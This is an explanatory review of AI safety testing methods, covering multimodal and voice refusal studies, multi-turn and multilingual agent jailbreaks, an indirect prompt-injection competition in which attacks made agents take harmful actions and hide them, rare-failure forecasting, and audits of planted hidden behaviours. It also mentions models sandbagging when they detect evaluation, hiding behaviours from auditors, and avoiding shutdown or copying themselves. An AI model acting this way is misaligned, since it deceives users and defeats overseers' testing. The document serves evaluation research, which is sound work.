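Wang and colleagues tested whether two models would refuse 520 harmful requests presented in 11 forms, including text, images, audio, video and combinations of these. The better model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, refused more than 90% of requests that used one channel, but only about 75% of those that combined channels. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused only about half of the combined requests. A suite that only tested each channel separately would have missed this weakness.

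The paper's claim that the interaction between channels is the only cause is too strong, because combining channels also changes how the request is structured. A text-only version with the same structure would help separate the two effects. Both models are small, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial ones.

Safety includes helping users in danger as well as refusing dangerous requests. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help a distressed user who has been hurt in an argument. They gave four companies' models the same account of about 120 words through voice apps, text apps and developers' programming interfaces (APIs), and collected 30 responses in each case. The table shows how many responses told the user to get medical care and how many asked about the user's current safety or injuries.

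| Company's model | Medical care: API | Medical care: voice app | Medical care: text app | Safety question: API | Safety question: voice app | Safety question: text app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT | 30 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Grok | 30 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All four systems gave medical advice less often in their voice apps. Grok's drop from 30 to 10 is far too large to be chance, but a drop from 30 to 25 is only borderline significant on its own (p ≈ 0.05).

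Lee and colleagues argue that shorter spoken answers don't fully explain the drop. They note that GPT's median response was almost as long in the voice app (113 words) as in the text app (118 words). But the nine GPT voice responses without medical advice had a median of only 26 words, compared with 140 for the others, so length may explain much of GPT's drop. The Gemini results better support the researchers' argument, because Gemini's API responses were as short as its voice responses and always included medical advice.

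Testing through an API may not be enough. None of the 120 API responses included a question about the user's safety, compared with 49 responses in the voice apps and 55 in the text apps. A team that tested only the API would have underestimated how often safety questions appeared in the apps, and would have been too optimistic about medical advice given by voice.

These differences don't isolate the effect of the interface, since the APIs and apps used different models. For Gemini, the API test used 3.1 Flash-Lite and the apps used 3.5 Flash. Claude's API doesn't accept audio, so Claude received a transcript and measurements of the speaker's voice. The study also used only one story, so other emergencies might produce different results.

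### Another language or a longer conversation

The STING tests, which Petersen described, sent harmful requests to agents with tools, using 44 scenarios in four wordings each. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The score is the average percentage of a harmful task that the agent completed, so lower is better.

| Agent's model | Single English prompt | Several turns in English |
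|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |

The comparison overstates the effect of conversation length. The simulated attacker could try up to ten plans per prompt, each with up to ten turns, and the researchers kept the highest score, while the single prompt got only one attempt. Longer conversations and extra attempts don't guarantee higher scores, though, since an older method designed for chatbots got up to five multi-turn plans and scored lower than the single prompt with all five models.

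The researchers ran three of the models in English and six other languages. For each language, they estimated how much more or less likely a new plan was to succeed than in English, given that the earlier plans had failed. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, the 95% interval included no difference. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu.

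With 18 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such difference, so five suggest that language matters for some models. Talokar and colleagues are right that less widely used languages don't consistently weaken these agents, but they are still worth including in a suite, since the English results alone would have made Gemini 3 Flash look safer than it was in Urdu.

As with Llama in the SafeAudit tests, a low score might only reflect a weak agent. The researchers checked this with harmless tasks and found similar scores across languages (74% to 79% for Qwen3-Next, for example). But the transcripts suggest that Qwen3-Next's lower vulnerability in Hindi and Telugu came mainly from clumsy tool use. It made many of the harmful calls without achieving the attacker's aim, so it wasn't necessarily safer.

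### Instructions that arrive in tool results

The previous tests mostly check that behaviour is the same through both channels, but an agent should sometimes respond differently to text in a tool result. If a customer types "cancel my booking", the travel assistant should start to cancel it. If the same words appear in an airline's baggage rules, the assistant should treat them as part of the document and keep answering the customer's question.

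This is hard to guarantee because the harness puts both texts into the model's context, and the model has to determine which one carries the customer's authority. Researchers call a prompt injection indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads rather than in the user's message. An indirect injection differs from the wrong or missing tool results discussed earlier because the tool may be working correctly and return exactly what the page contains.

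*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to measure the risk. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving tool use, coding and control of a computer screen. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in the final reply.

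All 13 models were vulnerable. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2% of the total.

The researchers call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But in other ways the rates may be too low:

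- An attack that caused harm but left a clue in the reply usually counted as a failure.
- Participants submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The lower headline rates also include attempts that nobody submitted.
- An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one.

The differences between models also need careful interpretation, because participants chose which models to attack, though without knowing their names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of only three models that ran with reasoning turned on.

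Dziemian and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks and found that six test indirect injection. None of the eight covers coding agents or checks whether the agent hides what it did. The two that don't test indirect injection are AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench, both of which SafeAudit examined. A good score on either is therefore little evidence of how an agent handles instructions in tool results. Most developers' own tests won't cover this either, since Dai and colleagues found that very few agent projects test for adversarial attacks.

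For the travel assistant, a useful paired test would put the same harmless marker instruction in a customer's message and in a search result. The assistant should follow the instruction only when it comes from the customer. The test should also include a question that the search result answers, because an assistant that ignored every tool result would resist the instruction but couldn't report flight prices.

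## How can testers find behaviour that occurs only rarely?

Suppose the travel assistant charges the wrong card once in 100,000 requests. Testers would have about a 1% chance of seeing this at least once in 1,000 tests (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰), but the agency should expect it about 100 times in 10 million real requests.

Researchers have found ways to learn more from each test than whether it passed or failed. These methods work fairly well when ordinary inputs have a small chance of producing the behaviour, but they can fail completely when the behaviour depends on a trigger that never appears in the tests.

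### What a clean set of tests rules out

If a failure has probability p in each independent test, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

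| Tests with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A model that handles all 520 safely could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts.

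Kaur also calculates how well a clean result supports a claim that a new model has halved the failure rate. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely without the improvement as with it, which is very weak evidence. A tester needs about 0.69 ÷ (p × 0.5) prompts, where p is the old rate, to make a clean result half as likely without the improvement as with it. That is 138 prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, but about 139,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare ones.

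The rule of three applies only to the kind of input the testers sampled. A thousand typed requests without a failure give no bound for phone calls, and ten prompts run 100 times each are not 1,000 independent requests. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper about agents that face the same decisions repeatedly, uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting data. If developers can accept that 2% of conversations reach a new situation, they can stop after 150 in a row that don't (3 ÷ 0.02). According to the paper, the 95% figure is only approximate if developers check after every conversation, because the rule assumes that they chose n in advance. The count also has to start again when the mix of tasks changes.

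Testers can get a realistic sample by reusing old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take the beginnings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. Developers can then predict how often the new model will misbehave and check the prediction after release. But old conversations don't cover the use of features that customers have never had.

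### Using near misses to forecast failures

A test usually records only whether one answer was acceptable, so a pass doesn't show how close the model came to failing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response to that query shows a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so a small evaluation can forecast how likely the riskiest query in a much larger deployment is to produce the behaviour.

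The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

They then take the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Let S be the share of queries that score above a given value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions ln S is close to a straight line at the top end:

ln S = a × score + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten scores. The riskiest of n queries should be about as risky as the score that one query in n exceeds, so they set S = 1/n and solve:

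forecast score for n queries = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.

This small example uses 1,000 evaluation queries and, for simplicity, fits the line to two points instead of ten. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Measured |
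| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by about 0.29, which gives a ≈ −8.00 and b ≈ −22.38. No query in the evaluation had more than about a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 2%.

Jones and colleagues call this forecast the worst-query risk. They also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Their third forecast, the aggregate risk, is the chance that at least one answer in the deployment shows the behaviour. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query is fairly safe. With 10,000 queries that each have a 0.01% chance of eliciting the behaviour, it is 63%.

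### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments tested whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. For each of 19 questions, another model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. Repeated sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly calculated directly the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence or keyword.

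They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast worst-query risk for as many as 90,000 queries, up to 900 times the sample size. Their method fitted a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
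| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better each time, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so many of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities.

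Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce it more than half the time.

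The researchers also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used multiple-choice questions and varied the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The average error in the worst-case probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where the model had never favoured the bad option during the evaluation, the errors rose to 14 and 18 points respectively. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

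In all these experiments, the evaluation queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of question.

### A harder test with real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

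Schwarzer and Niekum break the forecast errors down by source. Chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only about a third of the time. The true scores may follow a curve instead of a line, which can push the forecast either way. If the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the evaluation lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low.

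In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer search had optimised against it. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The evaluation scores therefore usually came from ordinary attempts to get the password, and a line fitted to those scores did not predict how well the optimised attacks would work.

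Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast becomes more accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the model hadn't trained on. The training needs examples of the rare inputs, so it doesn't help with a kind of input that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

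### Making rare answers more common, then correcting for it

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each question. The table shows the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer.

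| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models look almost equally safe when each gives one answer per question, but when each gives 10,000, Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful answer to about four times as many questions as Olmo.

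Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions with only harmless answers would appear to have a harmful one. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that false alarms were much rarer than one in 10,000, at least for Olmo's answers.

The cheaper method is importance sampling, which means sampling from a source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. They sample answers from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer a weight:

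weight = (probability of this answer from the original model) ÷ (probability of this answer from the unsafe version).

The estimated risk is the sum of the weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in five. There is a 95% chance that 500 samples from the original will include no harmful answers, while 500 from the unsafe version will include about 100. Their average weight is about 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

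The method is unreliable if the two versions fail in different ways. If the original sometimes produces a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never does, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the two versions or by switching to the original after the first part of an answer.

The method's estimates matched those from repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out questions for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, so it didn't directly test the method on the rarest behaviour. The method also needs access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering, so they don't show how well the method works for agents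 with tools.

Small changes in a question's wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword each question in 25 ways that kept the meaning. For one hateful question, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15% with the riskiest rewording. A suite that uses one wording per question could therefore miss most of the risk, however many answers it samples.

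Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst case on unseen queries, but this was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set. The evaluation used 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries and the simulated deployment used the other 70%, so the deployment was only about 2.3 times as large. The split was also random, so nearly every "unseen" query was a rewording of a question already in the evaluation.

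In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton look for unusual inputs instead of unusual answers. Two of their four methods draw more inputs from the regions most likely to produce the chosen output, then correct for the oversampling. The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues sample answers directly from a distribution tilted towards the rare behaviour. According to Angell and colleagues, those experiments mainly measured the readability of stories from a small model, so they are only indirect evidence about safety failures.

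### How likely is the next run to show something new?

All of these methods need testers to name the behaviour first. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next run will show a pattern that no earlier run has shown:

chance of a new pattern ≈ (patterns seen exactly once) ÷ (number of runs).

If 500 runs of the travel assistant each show one pattern of behaviour, and 25 patterns appear exactly once, the chance that the next run shows a new pattern is about 25 ÷ 500, or 5%. This estimate comes from setting aside each run in turn and checking whether its pattern appears in the other 499. For 25 of the runs it doesn't, so 5% of the runs would have shown a new pattern.

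AgentAssay's Chao1 formula also uses patterns seen once, but it estimates how many patterns remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to release a system, because a thousand unseen patterns may matter little if users almost never encounter them.

The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on its error that holds for any distribution. For 500 runs and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is about 23 percentage points, so the true chance of a new pattern could be as high as 28%. The actual error will often be much smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of one point would take more than 250,000 runs.

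*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to tests of AI agents. Developers tend to check their results repeatedly and stop when the numbers look good, which makes a misleadingly low figure more likely. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound that is valid at all steps simultaneously, so developers can stop whenever it falls below their target.

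The researchers tested the bound on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. A model identified the failures, and the researchers grouped these into 538 types. They drew sessions at random, with replacement, so they knew the true chance of a new failure at every point. At a 95% confidence level, the bound held at every point in 97.3% of the trials. It was also tighter than two bounds based on the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

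On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of future sessions would show a new type of failure. That is a lot of testing for a modest assurance, and the result depends on how the researchers grouped the failures. The 538 types came from at most 1,033 failed sessions, an average of fewer than two sessions per type. Broader types would have made new ones rarer and allowed testing of the same agent to stop sooner.

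Having people check every session for failures is expensive, so Li and colleagues also tried using a model's labels with human-quality checks on some of them. One version cut the checks from 3,045 to 896 but needed 8,943 sessions. The other needed 6,291 sessions and 3,297 checks, more of both than checking every session.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate from situations that never came up in testing to those that came up too few times to judge, such as the use of a payment tool that has run only once. Neither measure accounts for how serious a failure is. Li and colleagues point out that a very rare failure could still do enormous harm, and that no method based on sampling can rule this out.

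### A small chance or a rare trigger

A behaviour can be rare because it has a small chance of appearing on any request, or because it almost always follows a condition that is itself rare. The overall rate is

P(behaviour) = P(trigger) × P(behaviour when the trigger is present),

plus any cases without the trigger. Imagine two versions of the travel assistant. Version A books the wrong day at random on one request in 100,000. Version B does it every time a customer writes a date in a particular unusual format, which one customer in 100,000 does.

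| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 10 million requests | 100 | 100 |
| 300,000 repeats of one ordinary request | 95% chance of at least one failure | No failures |
| One request with the unusual date | Almost certainly works | Fails |
| The affected customer tries again | Almost certainly works | Fails again |

Version B may be more dangerous if an attacker could learn the trigger and use it on purpose. It is also easier to fix once someone has found the trigger, because developers can reproduce the failure.

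Forecasting works for version A but fails for version B. In 1,000 evaluation queries, there is a 99% chance that none has the unusual date. Every measured elicitation probability then comes from an ordinary request, and extrapolating from the highest might give a worst-query risk of 2% for 100,000 queries, as in the earlier example. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries has the unusual date, and the elicitation probability for such a query is 100%. Fitting a better curve wouldn't help because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecast from common inputs can predict scores on rare inputs if the common scores carry little information about the rare ones.

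Importance sampling on the model's answers has the same limitation. It can correctly estimate a tiny risk for every ordinary request, but it gives no information about a request that isn't in the set. The rule of three still holds, because it allows for anything that didn't happen to appear in a random sample. A thousand clean tests give an upper bound of 0.3%. Version B's true rate is well below that, so the bound is correct but too high to be of much use.

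Some triggers can't appear in an ordinary test. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a model behaves badly only when it believes nobody is testing it, no number of tests it recognises will reveal the behaviour. Those tests aren't a random sample of real use, so the rule of three doesn't apply to the deployed system.

### Hiding a behaviour for auditors to find

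Testers can search for inputs that trigger a rare behaviour instead of waiting for one to turn up. Jones and colleagues say a search can mislead by finding an input so strange that no user would ever send it, or by trying the wrong inputs and finding nothing. Researchers can measure how often searches succeed by planting behaviours in models and checking whether auditors discover them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and others obvious, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. They then had an investigator agent examine the models with different sets of tools to compare how much each tool helped. The most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation.

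Success also varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents written for the purpose were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. More thorough training against confessing also made the audits harder. An auditor's success rate on one set of planted behaviours is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would find a behaviour that arose by accident. Finding an obvious behaviour is also not good evidence that an auditor could find one with a rare trigger.

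Planted behaviours can still help testers interpret an audit that finds nothing. Kaur shows that the interpretation depends on how often the audit reports a problem in models that have one and how often it does so in models that don't. Suppose these rates are 90% and 10%. A clean audit is then nine times as likely for a model without a problem as for a model with one (0.9 ÷ 0.1). A tester who initially put the chance of a problem at 10% would lower it to about 1.2% after a clean audit.

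If the audit also reports a problem in 85% of safe models, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.15 ÷ 0.1), and the 10% chance that the model is unsafe falls only to about 7%. Auditors therefore also need to test their methods on models without a planted behaviour. If they are concerned about a trigger that appears once in 100,000 requests, they need to measure the 90% detection rate on planted behaviours with triggers about as hard to find.

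## How can a suite be designed to reach more pathways?

Developers can reach many untested pathways with fairly few extra tests if they choose the conditions deliberately. Nine tests can cover every pair of settings in a system with 27 possible combinations, and one test generator has found real bugs in popular agents for less than a dollar each in model costs. Making generated tests realistic and judging their results correctly is harder, so people still have to check some of the work.

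### Nine tests for 27 combinations

Suppose the travel agency's customers can now type, phone or send photos. The search tool can work, return an error or return yesterday's fares. The main model can answer, or the backup can answer after an outage or after a safety classifier blocks the main model. Three input channels, three tool states and three model routes make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

These nine tests include every pair of settings exactly once:

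| Test | Input | Search tool | Model route tested | Routes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typed | Works | Main | Outage backup, classifier backup |
| 2 | Typed | Error | Outage backup | Main, classifier backup |
| 3 | Typed | Old fares | Classifier backup | Main, outage backup |
| 4 | Phone | Works | Outage backup | Main, classifier backup |
| 5 | Phone | Error | Classifier backup | Main, outage backup |
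| 6 | Phone | Old fares | Main | Outage backup, classifier backup |
| 7 | Photo | Works | Classifier backup | Main, outage backup |
| 8 | Photo | Error | Main | Outage backup, classifier backup |
| 9 | Photo | Old fares | Outage backup | Main, classifier backup |

The last column contains the 18 three-way combinations that the tests leave out. If a fault requires two particular settings, one of the nine tests will produce them, but if it requires three, the chance that any of the tests combines all three is 9 in 27, or one in three.

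Testers call this pairwise testing and the set of tests a covering array. The method doesn't account for how common each combination is. The nine tests leave out a phone call with a working search and the main model, which is probably what most callers get. The agency should add that combination and the same one for photos, making 11 tests.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the size of the system. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) gives an example in which nine tests cover every pair in a system with 72 combinations. A system with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 tests can cover every pair. Free tools such as ACTS and PICT generate these test sets.

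Some combinations may be impossible. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints rule out two of 36 combinations. If the agency's backup model doesn't accept photos, test 9 can't run, but deleting it would remove the only test of old fares with the outage backup. Developers therefore need to give the tool their constraints before it chooses the tests.

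### How many conditions does a failure need?

Pairwise testing works well only if most failures depend on one or two conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives evidence that this holds for much conventional software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the faults in those 109 recalls, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. For an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

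The medical figure may be too favourable, because simple failures are probably easier to describe than complicated ones. Pairwise testing also did less well on some other software, such as a planning system for a NASA spacecraft, where it detected over 80% of certain planning faults but only about half of the faults in the software's engine and interfaces. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, testing pairs is not enough, but testing all four-way to six-way combinations can provide very strong assurance.

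For agents, the order of events also matters. A payment that times out after a successful search differs from a search that times out after a payment, although both cases involve the same two tools. Kuhn and colleagues warn that combination testing may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events.

There is less evidence for language models. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates safety tests by combining types of harm with writing styles and persuasion techniques, with pairwise selection as an option. The most detailed recent results come from *M3-Test* (2026), in which Wan and Wang tested models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, giving 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions.

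Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly both in their original form and with each change applied alone, and Qwen3-VL did so for 658. When the researchers combined an image change with a text change, Qwen2.5-VL answered 28.7% of these questions wrong at least once, and Qwen3-VL answered 25.8% wrong at least once. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only a few characters in the question were altered, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made.

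Each question had 400 chances to fail, and only about 0.5% of the combined tests failed. A user who sends one blurred photo and one mistyped question is therefore unlikely to see a failure. But chance doesn't explain most of the failures, since about 90% recurred when the researchers reran the tests. The researchers also reviewed 71 of the more doubtful failures and upheld 80%, so grading errors may have slightly raised the number of failures reported.

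The researchers also compared ways to choose 25 combined tests per question. The table shows how many of the vulnerable questions each method found.

| How the tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Pairwise | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Combinations on which other models failed most | 80.0% | 80.2% |

Pairwise testing did better than chance but worse than the other two methods. The four settings were the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change, and pairwise testing guaranteed coverage only of combinations of any two. A failure that needs a particular blur with a particular typing error can depend on all four, so pairwise tests may miss it. The agency should therefore start with pairs, then add combinations that have caused trouble before.

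Past failures are useful but can take many model calls to collect. Wan and Wang estimate that testing 300 questions on a new model takes about 10,000 to 13,000 calls when earlier results from other models are available. Gathering those earlier results would take at least 327,000 more calls.

### HarnessTester and code that no test has reached

Combination tests start from a list of known settings. They don't help much when the untested pathway is an error-handling branch that nobody remembered. HarnessTester, the generator that Xiong and colleagues built after measuring the ten agents' tests, starts from the code instead:

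1. It runs the existing tests and picks model-dependent code that none of them reached.
2. It asks a model to write a test for that code. The instructions explain how to respect the harness's contracts, for example by giving a mock reply the same structure as a real one.
3. If the model needs a data format, it names the file and the definition it wants, and a search tool retrieves them from the agent's code.
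4. It runs the new test and has the model revise it, then moves on to other code that is still uncovered.

For the travel assistant, the model might look up the exact form of a declined payment before writing a mock bank that declines one.

The researchers gave HarnessTester and four general test generators two hours per project, all with the same small model, GPT-5 mini. HarnessTester's average coverage gains were 75.95% larger for lines and 84.76% larger for branches than those of the strongest competitor for each agent. These percentages compare the gains rather than final coverage. HarnessTester added about 26 percentage points to line coverage and 25 to branch coverage, which would raise average line coverage from 44% to 70% and average branch coverage from 41% to 67%.

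When the researchers removed the help with contracts, the gains were only about half as large. Two hours also raised the mutation score much more on small projects than on large ones. In OpenClaw, the largest project, the new tests detected another 185 inserted faults, but this raised the score by just 0.39 points.

Detecting real bugs is a better measure of a test generator than coverage. The researchers collected 250 bugs that the agents' developers had fixed and no existing test had exposed. To count as a detection, a generated test had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and a person had to confirm that it had found the same bug. HarnessTester detected 43 bugs (17.2%), compared with 2 for the best competitors and 15 for HarnessTester without the contract help. Model use cost $1.80 per bug found.

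HarnessTester missed 207 of the bugs even though the researchers told it which function or class contained each one. Developers looking for new bugs don't have that information, and they have no fixed version to confirm that a failing test has found a real bug. Even with the fixed versions, 7 of the 50 apparent detections were false alarms, typically because the test supplied impossible data or checked for behaviour that nobody had specified.

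HarnessTester still did well on the agents' current versions. The researchers had it test 100 functions in each codebase and inspected every failure. They found 122 genuine bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. They couldn't report 11 of the new bugs, which were in Roo Code, because its repository had been archived. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77, or about 90%. The model cost about $82, or 67 cents per genuine bug, not counting the time people spent reading failures.

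One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, which is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from its saved history. It missed a secret stored in a list inside another list. Dai and colleagues had found tests for this filtering, but the tests evidently didn't cover that case.

HarnessTester uses mock replies, so it is best at finding faults in how the harness handles an answer.

### FLARE's search through live conversations

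Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to find failures. In coverage-guided fuzzing, the software favours inputs that have reached something new. Hui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, adapted this method to systems in which several live agents work together:

1. One model reads the system's code and prompts and writes a specification. It covers each agent's task, the tools it should call, the order in which agents should act and when the work should end.
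2. Another model lists the behaviours expected of each agent and the valid sequences of agents. These lists are the obligations for coverage.
3. FLARE creates starting cases, each with a request, model settings and an initial order of agents.
4. It picks a case and may change one agent's model or temperature, or the order of the agents. It keeps the request the same so that the specification still applies.
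5. It runs the case, and a model matches the log to the lists. If coverage rises, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that case and that type of change again. If not, it becomes less likely to.
6. When time runs out, one model compares the logs with the specification and reports failures, and another checks the reports.

The researchers tested FLARE on 16 small open-source applications, each with 80 to 550 lines of code. FLARE covered 96.9% of the valid sequences of agents, compared with 87.4% for the best alternative. It covered about 91% of the behaviours within agents, only one percentage point more than the best alternative, which suggests that ordinary runs already reached most of these simple agents' behaviours.

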